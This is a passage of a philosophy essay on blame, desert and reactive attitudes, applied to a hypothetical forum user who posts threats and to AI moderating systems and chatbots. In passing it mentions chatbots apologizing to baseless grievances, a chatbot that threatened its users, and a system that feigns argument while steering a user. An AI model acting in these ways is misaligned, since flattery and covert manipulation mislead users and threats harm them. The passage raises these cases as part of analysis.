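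Watson observes that this history explains how Harris became cruel without showing that he wasn't. It also makes us see him as a victim as well as a killer, so we feel both sympathy for the boy and outrage at the man. In *Free Will XI*, a set of lecture notes, Holton quotes Watson's original wording for our reaction, which is "No wonder!" rather than "It had to be!" According to the same sister, most of Harris's eight siblings had gone on to live fairly normal lives, so there was little reason to think that such a childhood made murder inevitable. Holton wonders whether this answers the incompatibilists, whose real point might be that the childhood caused the murders, inevitable or not. But if causation is enough to excuse Harris, it excuses everyone, and the details of his childhood no longer matter.

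Watson thinks Harris understood moral demands and rejected them. Perhaps Harris's childhood matters because it destroyed his capacity for friendship and moral concern, which he did seem to lack. Watson replies that this incapacity was already obvious from the crime, before we knew anything about Harris's parents, and it did not soften our response. If the incapacity exempted Harris, it would also exempt everyone equally cruel, even those with happy childhoods.

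Agule, in *Being Sympathetic to Bad-History Wrongdoers*, also finds it plausible that Harris could respond to reasons. Harris planned and carried out a complicated crime and tried to avoid capture, which suggests that he knew how others would see it. But a psychiatrist diagnosed him with antisocial personality disorder, and doctors in later proceedings offered evidence of brain damage and post-traumatic stress disorder. Agule argues that even a complete medical record would leave us feeling torn, because blame and sympathy can both be fitting responses to the same man. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks our sympathy for wrongdoers with sad histories proves that blaming them is a mistake, since we can sympathize with Harris without thinking him less responsible.

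Watson also thinks readers may be uncomfortable because they suspect they would have turned out like Harris in his place. This suspicion makes them feel less entitled to condemn him, but it doesn't make him any less cruel. Watson adds that if wrongdoers' histories affect how we should respond to them, much of our everyday blame is hasty, because we seldom know those histories.

### What a causal model could show about Daniel

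For a compatibilist, a causal model of Daniel is useful as evidence about his capacities. What would have stopped him from posting the threats matters more than what led him to post them. Suppose a moderator had warned him, while he was typing, that he was about to lose his account. If he would have stopped, he could recognize a reason and act on it even in the state he was in that night. This would be enough for reactivity on Fischer and Ravizza's definition, although wanting to keep an account is hardly a moral reason. To test his receptivity, we could ask whether he would have seen anything wrong with a stranger sending the same threats to his mother.

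The pile-on mainly explains his motive, because it accounts for his anger and perhaps for the timing. It bears on capacity only if it overwhelmed him so completely that he could not have responded to any reason. His conduct in earlier arguments on the forum would be some evidence of whether it did. The pile-on might still reduce his blame as a provocation, but that is a separate argument from missing capacity.

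Lost sleep, by contrast, gave him no reason to hate his manager, but may have made it harder for him to stop himself. If he was well rested when he restrained himself in the past, those occasions are weaker evidence that he could have done so this time. What he did on other nights when he had slept as badly would be better evidence.

The abuse Daniel suffered as a child could have contributed to his motive or damaged a capacity. It may have taught him to expect cruelty from people in authority, which would help explain why his dismissal enraged him. It may instead have left him unable to control his impulses, or to see another person's fear as a reason to stop. A statistical link between abuse and later threats is consistent with both explanations. His past restraint and his knowledge of the rule support the first.

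A cause can therefore strongly predict an action while hardly excusing it. The pile-on might have raised the probability that Daniel would post threats from 20% to 90% just by making him want to. A system that treated the best predictors as the best excuses would wrongly count the pile-on as a strong excuse.

### How much capacity is enough

Mele tests the weak requirement on reactivity with the example of Fred, a man whose fear of leaving his house is so strong that he hasn't gone out for ten years, even for his daughter's wedding. He would have left if the house had been on fire, so he can react to at least one reason for leaving. But it seems harsh to hold him responsible for staying at home just because he would leave in a fire.

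Fischer and Ravizza reply that Fred is responsible but not blameworthy. His urges are strong but not irresistible, and someone with truly irresistible urges would not be responsible at all. They suggest that Fred's need for a drastic incentive could help explain why he isn't to blame, but they leave the theory of blameworthiness for later work. Their reply preserves their definition of responsibility, but a system that has to decide whether to blame Daniel also needs a theory of blameworthiness.

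Todd and Tognazzini raise a different problem with the case of Tony, who slaps you to amuse a friend. He can see that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them but, strangely, he can't see that yours is one too. His reasoning seems responsive enough in general, yet it would be unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not recognize. Fischer and Ravizza might say that such an odd pattern doesn't count as understandable. But then Tony would also not be responsible for slapping Jessica, whose pain he knows matters.

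One possible repair, which seems right, is to require that the person could recognize the actual reason against the act. By that test, Daniel had enough capacity to be blameworthy if, even when tired and angry, he could see that his threats would frighten this particular man and could hold back for that reason. Evidence that he is sensible at work or kind to his friends would not be enough to show that he could.

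Suppose Daniel could hold back, but only with great effort. Under Fischer and Ravizza's definition, a person is either responsible or not, but ordinary blame comes in degrees. Agule mentions several philosophers who argue that responsibility based on reasons-responsiveness can be partial. A natural measure is how strong a reason the person would have needed to hold back. Daniel's lost sleep is a poor excuse if a mild warning would have stopped him, but the case for mitigation is stronger if only a police officer at the door would have.

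This measure can go wrong because people also need strong reasons to give up something they badly want to do. A man is no less to blame because he hates his manager enough to risk prison. Compatibilists can answer that difficulty reduces blame when it comes from an impaired capacity, as with Fred's phobia or Daniel's exhaustion, but not when it comes from a strong bad motive. If Daniel lost control because he was exhausted, he probably also snapped at people he likes that week and regretted it. If he lost control only with the manager, hatred is the more likely explanation.

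Wolf admits that we often can't tell how hard it was for someone to act better, so we won't always know whether they are blameworthy. Russell points out that a critic could go further, since undiscovered facts about Rose's psychology might fully explain why she didn't grade her papers, and we might never know. Wolf can reply that an explanation of Rose's choice excuses her only if it shows that something kept her from using her abilities, so we would still need evidence about her capacities.

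### Predicting a failure and showing an incapacity

A 90% forecast does not show that Daniel was unable to stop himself, because a failure can be predictable without any incapacity. Frankfurt suggests that Black could predict Jones's decision from a twitch that always crosses Jones's face when he is about to choose one option and never when he is about to choose the other. Jones still makes the decision for his own reasons. Similarly, a shop owner might be 99% sure that an honest cashier won't steal, without thinking that she is physically or mentally unable to. Incapacities can also be unpredictable. Nobody could have foreseen the driver's first seizure, although it took away his control entirely.

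Fischer thinks our responsibility should not "hang on a thread" by depending on whether the laws of nature involve probabilities of 99% or 100%. If Fischer is right, raising the forecast about Daniel from 90% to 99.9% would not excuse him. The remaining 10% in the current forecast doesn't prove that Daniel could have stopped, because the ten people in a hundred who don't post threats may have slept better than he did or had a friend call at the right moment.

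A forecast of what a person will do can be evidence about their capacities if we know how it changes with the reasons they have. Suppose a reliable experiment shows that 90 of every 100 people in Daniel's position post threats if nobody intervenes, but only 30 do so after a moderator's warning. Of the 70 who hold back after the warning, at most 10 would have held back without it, so the warning stops between 60 and 70 of the 90 who would otherwise have posted. If Daniel is one of those 90 and nothing else sets him apart from the rest, the chance that a warning would have stopped him is between 67% and 78%. That is fairly good evidence that he could respond to reasons, and it is consistent with the original 90% forecast.

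If the warning made no difference, that would be some evidence of incapacity, but not proof. Frankfurt's stubborn Jones ignores a terrible threat because he has made up his mind, and Frankfurt does not think this makes him any less responsible. The model would have to test other kinds of reasons, such as a plea from a friend or a message from the manager's frightened family. It would begin to look as though Daniel could not respond only if he would have ignored all of them.

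Hard incompatibilists can grant that Daniel had the capacity and still object that, if determinism is true, the past made it impossible for him to use it that night. The philosopher R. Jay Wallace, a compatibilist whom Russell quotes, presses a similar point against Wolf. He says incompatibilists will ask why the physical impossibility of using a power isn't enough like paralysis to count as an obstacle. A compatibilist can answer that a paralyzed man can't move however much he wants to, whereas Daniel would have stopped if he had cared more about the fear he was causing. Daniel didn't choose how much he cared, but Wolf accepts that nobody has that kind of control and thinks blame doesn't require it.

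## Strawson on engaging with people or managing them

The argument over Daniel has so far been about whether having a capacity he failed to use is enough to make him deserve blame. In *Freedom and Resentment*, P. F. Strawson (1963) argues that people can understand why they blame each other, and why they should continue to, without answering that question.

Strawson describes a dispute between optimists and pessimists. The optimists think that the good effects of blame and punishment justify them, even if determinism is true. The pessimists answer that this is the wrong sort of justification, because wrongdoers must deserve blame and nobody could deserve it if determinism were true. Strawson agrees that the optimists have left something out, but he thinks it is a set of ordinary human feelings, not a special kind of freedom.

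### Resentment and the pleas that soften it

If someone steps on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if they had done it out of contempt, but you won't resent it in the same way. Strawson calls feelings such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness "reactive attitudes". They respond to the good will, ill will or indifference in what other people do, and they rest on a demand that others show us some basic regard. We make the same demand on behalf of strangers, so we can feel indignant when they are wronged, and we accept that it applies to us, so we can feel guilty. Daniel's manager may resent the threats, another user who reads them may be indignant, and Daniel may feel guilty the next morning.

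Strawson sorts the pleas that soften resentment into two families. Pleas in the first family, such as "He didn't know", "He was pushed" and "It was the only way", show that the injury didn't come from ill will. They include both justifications and excuses. Suppose Daniel's posts were lines from a film that he and his manager used to quote to each other, and he expected a laugh. The manager would have nothing to resent, but would still see Daniel as someone from whom he can demand consideration.

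The other family changes how we see the person. "He's only a child" and "He's a hopeless schizophrenic" give us reason to suspend resentment, gratitude and the rest toward him altogether, as exemptions do. Strawson also includes "He has been under very great strain recently", which might cover Daniel's sleepless week. He adds that we tend to see people this way if they were "peculiarly unfortunate" in their early lives, which might cover the abuse.

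But that tendency isn't a reliable guide. Readers of Robert Harris's life story can feel sympathy and outrage at the same time. Strawson's own test is whether something makes the person incapable of ordinary adult relationships. Nothing suggests that Daniel is incapable of them. In a closer case, we would need a finer test, such as reasons-responsiveness.

### Two attitudes toward a person

When we take what Strawson calls the participant attitude, we relate to someone as a person we can resent, thank, forgive or argue with. In the objective attitude, we instead see them as something to manage, treat or train. We can still feel fear, pity and even some kinds of love for them, but not resentment or gratitude. Strawson writes of someone seen this way that "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him". You can also negotiate with him, but you can only pretend to reason with him.

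We naturally take the objective attitude toward very young children and severely deluded people. We can also choose to take it toward ordinary adults, to get relief from a difficult relationship, to plan a policy, or out of curiosity. For example, the manager might decide to treat Daniel's messages purely as a security problem. Strawson thinks nobody can sustain this attitude toward an ordinary adult for long.

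The two attitudes often mix. When parents punish a small child, they are partly training the child and partly preparing for when the child can be held responsible for their actions. A psychoanalyst suspends blame during treatment, but the treatment aims to make suspending blame unnecessary.

### Two arguments about determinism

Strawson first considers why we sometimes stop resenting people. We stop because they were, for example, ignorant, deluded or too young, and determinism doesn't imply that any of these is true of everyone. If determinism is true, it applies to all behavior, so it can't be what separates children from adults. Strawson thinks it would be grotesque to picture growing up as a gradual move from determined to undetermined behavior.

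An incompatibilist can reply that a compulsion excuses someone perhaps because its origins were beyond their control, rather than because it's abnormal. In that case determinism would give everyone the same excuse without making everyone abnormal, which is roughly what Pereboom's four cases are meant to show. Strawson has shown that people don't appeal to determinism when they stop resenting someone, but they might be overlooking an excuse it provides.

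He also argues that we could not give up resentment even if a theory gave us reason to, because we are too deeply committed to the ordinary relationships that leave us open to it. He compares this with our habit of learning from experience, which we can refine but never chose and could not drop. Strawson adds that if we did have the choice, the rational way to make it would be to ask what human life would gain or lose, and the truth of determinism would have no bearing on which choice was rational.

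Allais's *Freedom and Forgiveness* collects some of the objections to this appeal to human nature. Ishtiyaque Haji points out that thinking about a person's history can change how we feel about them, so thinking about the causes of all action might do so too. Pereboom believes we could live without the reactive attitudes. Saul Smilansky agrees with Strawson that we can't give them up, but thinks they rest on an illusion. Smilansky's objection is the hardest to answer, because a way of seeing people can be inescapable and still be inaccurate.

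Allais suggests a reply that draws on Kant. When we take the objective attitude, we explain Daniel's posts as the latest link in a chain of causes. When we take the participant attitude, we explain them by what he took to be a reason for posting. If these are different kinds of explanation, neither rules out the other. A forecast based on abuse and lost sleep would then be compatible with the manager's own explanation, that Daniel wanted to frighten him. The reply depends on the claim that reasons don't explain actions by causing them, which many philosophers reject.

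One reply to Haji and Pereboom is Seth Shabo's argument, cited in Jeppsson's (2024) *Retributivism and the objective attitude*, that we can't be deeply involved with someone without taking it personally when they spread malicious gossip about us. That is plausible for friends and lovers, but it shows much less about strangers on a forum.

### Resentment and power

Another worry is that resentment often has little to do with wrongdoing. *Who is responsible* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) draws on Kate Manne and Michelle Ciurria, who argue that reactive attitudes often follow differences in power and keep vulnerable groups subordinate. Someone who steps on your foot may feel no need to apologize because people like you don't usually get apologies. If you complain, others may then treat you as the problem.

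Strawson concedes part of this. He warns that these feelings are full of self-deception and hidden cruelty, and he allows us to criticize particular ones. If people resent a woman merely for complaining, we can object, in Strawson's own terms, that she showed no ill will. But he gives little guidance about which feelings to trust, which is a problem for any machine that learns from them. For example, if employees were afraid to complain on Daniel's forum, a system that learned about wrongdoing from the complaints there might learn that threatening a manager is outrageous and that humiliating an employee is not.

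### Whether blame shows respect

When we blame people, we treat them as able to meet our demands. Strawson thinks resentment and indignation involve seeing the wrongdoer as a member of the moral community who has violated its demands, and that accepting punishment belongs with these attitudes. A system that punished people only to control them would not involve seeing them as members of that community. The philosopher Christopher Bennett goes further and defends a "right to be punished", because he thinks nobody would want others merely to manage them.

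Jeppsson accepts that blame between equals can express respect, but denies that harsh retributive punishment does. She compares such punishment to an old method of dog training. The trainer teaches the dog a command and punishes disobedience only once she thinks the dog has learned it. She makes demands, believes the dog can meet them and may even feel insulted when it doesn't. But the relationship lacks reciprocity, because if the dog snarls when she twists its ear, she never considers that it might have a fair complaint.

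Jeppsson finds the same gap in criminal courts, even in an imaginary society without prejudice. A friend you blame can blame you back, walk away or change your mind about what was wrong, but a defendant can't put the judge on trial, leave, or win by persuading the court that the law is mistaken. An activist who takes pigs from a farm and rehomes them as pets may sincerely believe he rescued them, but the court must still treat it as theft. Judges can still offer a defendant reasons and listen to his defense, so Jeppsson concludes that their attitude is at best a mix of engaging with him and managing him.

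Jeppsson argues that equality before the law doesn't make retributivism more respectful than the alternatives. Retributivists might point out that a judge who committed the same crime would face the same court, but their opponents believe in that equality too. She also mentions American former prisoners who watched documentaries about Norway's rehabilitative prisons and commented online that the guards there treated prisoners like human beings. Online comments are weak evidence, but they count against the idea that people feel respected only when they are punished for the sake of punishment.

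Jeppsson admits that other systems may do no better at reciprocity, so retributivists can still defend punishment in other ways, such as by appealing directly to desert. But her argument does show that holding Daniel to a standard he can meet isn't enough for a machine to respect him.

### Whether a machine can take the participant attitude

The system that made the forecast about Daniel is built to predict what he will do, and it could also choose the message most likely to change that. This resembles the objective attitude, but that attitude is a way of seeing someone, so a program that doesn't see people in any way doesn't have it. The people who run the program may well have it. Strawson noticed that only the authorities could act on advice to treat all offenders objectively, and he feared that such treatment would spread to everyone. A platform that scores every user for risk already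 treats people who have done nothing wrong this way.

Strawson's claim that we can't give up resentment doesn't help here, because it is about human nature, and a machine may have no resentment to give up. His point about rational choice still applies. He thought people would never really face the "godlike choice" between keeping attitudes like resentment and abandoning them, but companies face a version of it whenever they decide how a machine should deal with people. By his standard, they should ask what those people would gain or lose.

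In *Statistically responsible artificial intelligences*, Smith and Vickers (2021) ask when a machine would be a fair target of resentment, but their answer also bears on whether a company could build a machine that takes the participant attitude and resents people. They argue that full members of the moral community must be able to have the reactive attitudes, understand them as demands and respond to them. Because emotions are part of these attitudes, a machine that behaves like a person but has no inner life can only seem to make demands. A machine with real emotions and a will of its own could qualify as a full member.

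Nobody can look inside a machine to check, but Smith and Vickers point out that we can't look inside our neighbors either, and we judge them by what we observe. The comparison is weaker for language models because they learn from human writing, including angry writing, and so can produce a convincing rebuke whether or not they feel anything.

Other philosophers consider inner life less important. In *Robots and reactive attitudes*, Antill (2024) argues that it could be fitting to hold attitudes such as love toward a sophisticated AI even if it lacked consciousness. Even if that is right, it doesn't follow that the AI could love or resent anyone in return.

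Ho argues in *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots* that a machine's lack of feeling changes what it has reason to do. In one example, Jane falls on the stairs and Charlie, a stranger, walks past without a sign of concern. Jane has reason to resent this because people owe each other some concern simply as fellow participants in human life. Ho thinks robots without emotions or consciousness lack the reasons that come from this relationship, even if they follow moral rules perfectly. A moderating system could still have good reasons to warn Daniel, such as protecting the manager, but on Ho's view it would lack the reason a human reader has to express indignation on the manager's behalf.

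Feelings would not be enough anyway, if Jeppsson is right about reciprocity. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) similarly argues that an apology requires two parties who recognize each other as moral agents and can change their behavior on purpose, and that chatbots are not such agents. Part of its evidence is that many chatbots forget each conversation when it ends, which is less true now that some keep memories. It also notes that chatbots tend to apologize whenever a user expresses a grievance, even a baseless one. If Daniel accused a chatbot of siding with his manager and it apologized automatically, it would not have taken his complaint seriously.

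Designers could still reproduce part of the participant attitude. Suppose Daniel tells the moderating system that the manager threatened him first, and he has the messages to prove it. If the system revises its judgment of him, his reasons have counted as they would in an argument with a person. But if it only uses his answer to choose which message to try on him next, it is steering him under the pretense of an argument.

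### Blaming, judging and reporting

A machine can be useful without blaming anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) distinguishes blaming someone from judging that they are blameworthy. For example, a criminal may know that his partner did something terrible and feel only admiration for the skill involved. People can also blame someone they know isn't at fault.

In the broad sense of "blame", a condemning judgment is enough. The narrower sense is more helpful with machines, because in the broad sense any program that labeled posts "culpable" would be blaming the people who wrote them. Gary Watson complains that if blame were only judgment, we would be "moral clerks" who record other people's faults from a distance. A machine could plausibly record faults this way without resenting anyone.

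The system could also report that other people would blame Daniel. A survey could confirm that most users of this forum would blame him, but it couldn't settle whether he is blameworthy, because they might blame him even if he were blameless. A hard incompatibilist could accept the survey result and still deny that Daniel is blameworthy. A system that presents the majority's opinion as its own verdict hides this difference and reproduces the power imbalances behind that opinion.

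Asking "How could you do that to him?" is different again, because it confronts Daniel and calls for an answer. Whether a machine that asks this is blaming Daniel depends on the theory of blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, R. Jay Wallace holds that blame requires an emotion such as resentment. On that view, a machine without emotions can't blame. T. M. Scanlon thinks blaming someone means judging that they have damaged a relationship and changing one's attitudes and intentions toward them accordingly. A system that restricts Daniel's account changes how it responds to him, but it is doubtful that it ever had a relationship with him.

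Angela Smith's theory leaves more room for machines to blame people, because she thinks blame is a form of protest and need not involve any particular emotion. Díaz and Blatter, in *Reasons to Respond to AI Emotional Expressions*, note that emotional expressions serve as appeals as well as revealing feelings. Shouting, for instance, is a way of urging people to back off, and AI systems can imitate such expressions. A warning to Daniel might therefore work as an appeal with no anger behind it. If it is also a protest, the most natural view is that the forum's members or owners are protesting through the machine, as they might through a sign on a wall.

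### Standing to blame

A person can be blameworthy even though a particular critic is in no position to blame them, or, as philosophers say, lacks standing. *Why does possessing standing to blame matter* lists three widely recognized conditions that make blame inappropriate. The first is that the critic has no stake in the wrongdoing. The other two are that the critic has shown a similar fault, or is complicit in the wrongdoing, and hasn't made adequate efforts to put that right.

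Whether a machine has a stake depends largely on its job. A moderating system acts for a forum whose members have an interest in stopping threats, so its warning to Daniel is hardly meddling. A general-purpose chatbot has no such role. If Daniel mentions the threats while asking it for help with a job application, an unprompted rebuke looks much more like meddling. Ho uses Scanlon's account of blame to argue that robots are in general less suited than people to blame humans. But if the manager asks the chatbot whether Daniel is blameworthy, it can answer without needing a stake.

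The charge of hypocrisy is harder to apply to a machine. If a machine has no will, it has no moral faults and can't be a hypocrite. But Altehenger and Menges argue that the behavior of some AI systems can express a quality of will for which the systems themselves are blameworthy. If so, a chatbot that had threatened its own users would have little standing to rebuke Daniel. Some philosophers think hypocrites lose standing because they make an unjustified exception of themselves and so reject the equality of persons. Even if a machine can't be a hypocrite, it could treat Daniel unfairly by making unjustified exceptions for others, for example by condemning him while excusing the paying customers who joined the pile-on.

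Even if a machine can't be a hypocrite, it may still lack standing to blame people, just as a coffee table does. On some accounts, a critic's standing comes from being committed to the values that the wrongdoer violated. A machine that isn't committed to anything would then have no standing of its own, even if it had never done anything wrong. It might still deliver a rebuke on behalf of people who are committed to those values.

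If the forum lacks standing to blame Daniel, the most likely reason is complicity. Suppose its ranking system kept the pile-on at the top of Daniel's screen all week because angry posts kept people reading. If the same company's moderating system then rebukes him, he can fairly ask why the company helped provoke him. The company could regain some standing by admitting this and changing the ranking. In the meantime, it could still remove the threats, because it doesn't need standing to blame Daniel in order to protect the manager. The manager, who had no part in the pile-on, can still blame Daniel whatever the forum did.

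## Blame without desert

The forum can protect the manager by removing Daniel's threats, whatever Daniel deserves. Several philosophers likewise justify blame, or something close to it, by the good it does. Pereboom and Caruso reject basic desert and want to replace the blame that depends on it. Some compatibilists still say that wrongdoers deserve blame, but defend the practice as a whole by its results. For both groups, an explanation of what Daniel did matters largely because it can show which response would work.

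### Blame as moral protest

Pereboom thinks moral anger usually assumes that the wrongdoer deserves to suffer, so people who stopped believing in basic desert would tend to lose their anger too. In *Wrongdoing and the Moral Emotions* (2021), he proposes a stance of moral protest instead. Someone who takes this stance opposes a wrongdoer for what they did and may confront them, but aims to change something, such as the wrongdoer's future conduct. His two models are Mahatma Gandhi and Martin Luther King Jr., according to Pamela Hieronymi's review of the book.

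Nelkin's *Free Will Skepticism and Obligation Skepticism* lists the aims of this kind of blame as moral formation (helping the wrongdoer become a better person), protection and reconciliation. To pursue them, we can ask wrongdoers to explain their reasoning, tell them they acted wrongly, and ask them to work on whatever led them to do it. Caruso and Pereboom say this requires only that people be answerable. By this they mean that the act is connected to the person's capacity to judge reasons in a way that makes it fair to ask, "Why did you decide to do that?" It would make no sense to ask this of the driver who had a seizure, so hard incompatibilists can treat him differently from the burglar without saying that the burglar deserves to suffer.

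The manager, or a moderator acting for him, could ask Daniel why he posted the threats, tell him how frightening they were, and ask what he will do the next time he is that angry. If Daniel answers well and means it, the manager might forgive him, which for Pereboom means giving up the protest.

Hieronymi objects that her own anger has no such aims. She describes a chauvinist who complains about "lowering standards" to promote women, when the supposedly lower standards are the ones he already applies to men. She resents him in response to his disrespect, not in order to improve him, and she doesn't believe he could see things differently. She compares her resentment to her pride in her teenagers' accomplishments. Her pride builds their self-esteem, but she can't feel proud for that purpose.

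Hieronymi seems right that people can't resent someone just because it would be useful. But the anger she describes doesn't depend on the chauvinist deserving to suffer, so a hard incompatibilist could allow it. Pereboom objects to such anger on practical grounds, because it tends to make things worse. Hieronymi answers that perhaps the people on the receiving end should become less defensive. The objection matters less for a moderating system, since its designers already choose its responses partly for their effects.

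### The quarantine model

Protest may not stop someone who is about to carry out a threat. For such cases, Pereboom compares dangerous offenders with carriers of a dangerous disease. The American lawyer Clarence Darrow had already suggested in 1928 that we might one day isolate criminals as we isolate typhoid patients, without hatred (quoted in Logan and Prescott, 2025, *The Big Minority View*). Caruso has expanded Pereboom's comparison into what he calls the public health-quarantine model.

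In *Free Will Skepticism and Its Implications*, Caruso notes that many carriers of a disease are not responsible for catching it. We still think it is sometimes right to quarantine them, because people have a right to defend themselves and others from harm. If that right can justify confining carriers who don't deserve it, it can also justify confining dangerous offenders who don't. Caruso prefers this argument to one based on the greatest overall good, which might justify very harsh sentences if they deterred enough crime.

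Nelkin asks whether hard incompatibilists can appeal to rights. If the manager has a right to safety, other people presumably have a duty not to endanger him, but Pereboom accepts that determinism would threaten such duties. Nelkin thinks they may be threatened even if determinism is false, since chance gives people no more control over doing their duty than over anything else. She also considers whether rights could exist without corresponding duties. A woman alone in the world would presumably keep her rights, because other people would have duties to her if they existed. Similarly, people might keep their rights if they lack duties only because of how our universe happens to work. Pereboom can use this argument, since he thinks free agents are conceivable and bases his case against them on physics. Someone who rejects desert because of Galen Strawson's regress would find it harder to use,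 since the regress is supposed to hold in any universe.

The right of self-defense also limits the state, because it permits only the least restrictive measure that works. We don't quarantine people with colds, and Pereboom thinks some minor crimes justify no more than monitoring. Caruso, in *Free Will Skepticism and Criminal Behavior*, would fine a driver who runs a stop sign. He credits Neil Levy with suggesting that repeat offenders might pay more and eventually lose their licenses.

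The state would also have to look after the people it confines. Just as doctors try to cure patients in quarantine, prisons would have to try to rehabilitate offenders, and could not make their lives more miserable than safety requires. Caruso, in *Retributivism, free will skepticism and the public health-quarantine model*, says prisoners should lose only their liberty and keep their other rights, including the right to vote, study, get health care and phone their families.

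Caruso gives prevention priority over all of this. A health service needs quarantine only when it has failed to prevent an outbreak, and Caruso thinks criminal justice should likewise focus on causes of crime such as poverty, exposure to abuse, homelessness and mental illness. His model requires this preventive work, which Pereboom's analogy only permits.

To prevent the threats, Daniel's forum would have had to slow the pile-on before he reacted to it. Once he had posted threats, the forum could delete them, block him from contacting the manager, and ban him if that was not enough. Detaining him would require evidence that he was likely to attack the manager, and a forecast that he would post threats is not evidence of that.

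### Compatibilists who defend blame by its effects

Dennett defends non-basic desert and compares it with the penalty for a foul in sport. Pereboom, in his foreword to *Just Deserts* (2021), a debate between Caruso and Dennett, imagines judges who consider only what offenders did, within a system that exists to deter crime. He thinks these judges could sensibly call the penalties deserved. He also considers Dennett and Caruso quite close on the basics of free will. Neither wants to justify punishment by basic desert.

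Manuel Vargas gives blame a more specific purpose: making people better at recognizing moral considerations and acting on them. He thinks this effect justifies the practice as a whole, though not every act of blame has to improve someone. Daniel can therefore be blameworthy even if rebuking him would change nothing, just as a foul is still a foul in the last minute of a lost match. Vargas also thinks that people's capacities vary with their circumstances. If so, what Daniel could manage during a pile-on matters more than his self-control at work, and forum operators who want responsible users have to provide conditions in which people can behave responsibly.

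Victoria McGeer describes blame as scaffolding. On her view, people become and remain responsive to moral reasons partly because others expect it of them and complain when they fall short. By demanding an explanation, the manager treats Daniel as someone who can do better, which may help him to do better. A permanent ban would cut Daniel off from the people best placed to hold him to account.

Her view makes it harder to test Daniel's capacities by asking whether a warning would have stopped him. A warning might have prompted him to use a capacity he already had, or it might have given him support he needed to have that capacity at all. A moderator deciding what to do next can send a warning in either case. But nobody warned Daniel on the night of the threats, so how much he was to blame depends partly on whether he had the capacity without a warning.

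### Responsibility without blame

Hanna Pickard developed her view while working in a therapeutic community in England for people with personality disorders. Some patients harmed themselves or others. The staff couldn't treat them as helpless, because recovery depended on their learning to choose differently, but blame tended to damage the treatment. Pickard's solution is to hold patients responsible without what she calls affective blame, which consists of hostile feelings such as anger and contempt, along with a sense of being entitled to feel them. Staff can still apply consequences and ask a patient to explain what happened. Remembering the patient's history, which often includes abuse, helps staff do this with compassion.

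A moderating system could use what it knows about Daniel's childhood in the same way. It could tell him that the threats were wrong, that he was able to stop himself, and that he can't post for a month, while letting the abuse affect only its tone. Pickard's approach is harder to extend to the manager. Clinicians have taken on a duty to help their patients, but the manager has no such duty to Daniel. He might agree that the system should speak to Daniel without hostility and still feel very hostile himself.

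### Smilansky's case for illusion

Saul Smilansky agrees that nobody deserves blame in the basic sense, but thinks it would be dangerous if most people came to believe this. They might feel less guilt about their wrongs and less pride in their achievements. They might also care less about protecting the innocent from punishment, since the guilty wouldn't deserve it either. Most people already believe in desert, and Smilansky would largely leave that belief alone rather than promote it with lies.

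Caruso thinks belief in desert does more harm than good. He points out that the United States has long accepted that punishment must be deserved and proportionate, yet holds about 25% of the world's prisoners with 4.5% of its population. He also points out that people once feared morality would collapse without belief in God, yet violent crime rates are higher in highly religious countries than in more secular ones. These comparisons are weak evidence about what would happen if people stopped believing in desert, because countries differ in many other ways. The experiments on belief in free will don't settle the question either.

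Smilansky's advice would be awkward for a company that runs a chatbot. A philosopher can leave a useful illusion alone by not mentioning it, but a chatbot's users will ask about it. If Daniel asks whether he deserves to suffer for what he did, a chatbot that follows this advice has to evade the question or mislead him.

### Treating people as dangers

Critics worry that Caruso's quarantine model would treat offenders as dangerous objects. He replies that it respects prisoners' rights more than current prisons do. He adds that it still matters whether someone can respond to reasons, because this affects how much risk they pose, which preventive measures will work, and how to rehabilitate them.

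But these are all ways of managing someone. Arguing with a patient can't cure typhoid. When a detainee's release depends on risk, an assessor may likewise treat what he says in his own defense as a symptom. The HCR-20, a widely used guide to assessing the risk of violence, covers violent attitudes and the person's insight into their own risk. If Daniel insisted that the manager had threatened him first, an assessor might attribute this to poor insight, even if it was true. A humane quarantine therefore also needs something like Pereboom's protest, so that someone considers whether Daniel has a point.

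### Detention without end, or before any offense

Michael Corrado, who is also skeptical about free will, objects that if danger justifies detention, the detention can last as long as the danger does. Caruso points out that one in seven US prisoners is already serving a life sentence or one longer than they can expect to live. Most people become less dangerous with age, so he thinks fewer would die in prison under his model. He would set a maximum of about 20 years and allow extensions only if the state showed at regular intervals that the person was still a serious threat. Norway has a similar system. Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people there in 2011, was sentenced to 21 years, and the state can extend his detention by five years at a time.

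These rules would probably shorten many sentences, but they don't remove Corrado's worry. Someone who stays dangerous could still be detained for life, whatever his offense, because the argument from self-defense bases the length of detention on the danger he poses. A retributivist can say that an offender has served the sentence he deserved and must go free.

Corrado also objects that people can be dangerous before they commit any crime. Caruso answers that detaining them would violate their liberty and risk using them merely as means, and that governments would probably abuse the power. Screening people for violent tendencies could be invasive, and current methods produce too many false alarms. He therefore endorses Jean Floud and Warren Young's "presumption of harmlessness", which protects people who haven't offended from preventive detention, much as the presumption of innocence protects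 them from punishment.

Caruso allows exceptions in extreme cases. In one, a man is given a drug against his will that makes him virtually certain to murder someone within a week. There is no antidote, and monitoring him wouldn't be enough. Caruso would detain him for the week, and says the retributivists he has asked would do the same.

Better prediction weakens some of Caruso's answers. Suppose a forum restricts a hundred people in Daniel's position before they post anything, based on an accurate forecast that each has a 90% chance of posting threats. About ten of them would never have posted one. If the chance were 99%, only about one wouldn't have, and the others begin to resemble the drugged man. A system that works from public posts might also avoid invasive screening. Caruso says we should leave competent people free partly because we can't tell in advance which reasons will move them,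 but we could predict that with a good enough causal model. He also argues that his model has an advantage over retributivism because risk assessment keeps improving, but as it improves, he can rely less on our ignorance to protect people who have done nothing.

Caruso's points about liberty and abuse of power would still hold even if forecasts were perfect. Retributivists can object more simply to punishing Daniel in advance, because he can't deserve punishment for threats he hasn't made. But better prediction also helps Caruso by showing when a milder measure would work. In the earlier example, a warning reduced the number of people who posted threats from 90 in a hundred to 30. A forum that knew this could not justify banning all hundred in advance, because a warning would prevent most of the threats.

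### Restricting the innocent

Corrado also asks what would stop the state from threatening a potential offender's innocent family if that prevented a great deal of harm. Caruso replies that self-defense justifies restricting only the source of a threat, and only in proportion to the danger it poses. The police may not frame an innocent man to prevent a riot, because he isn't threatening to riot. Similarly, removing the manager might be the easiest way for the forum to end the threats, but he isn't the source of the danger.

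This protects people who pose no threat, but not those who pose one through no fault of their own, such as carriers of a disease. Pereboom's 2021 book is more restrictive about harming people in self-defense, because its central condition is that the person harmed poses the threat *wrongfully*.

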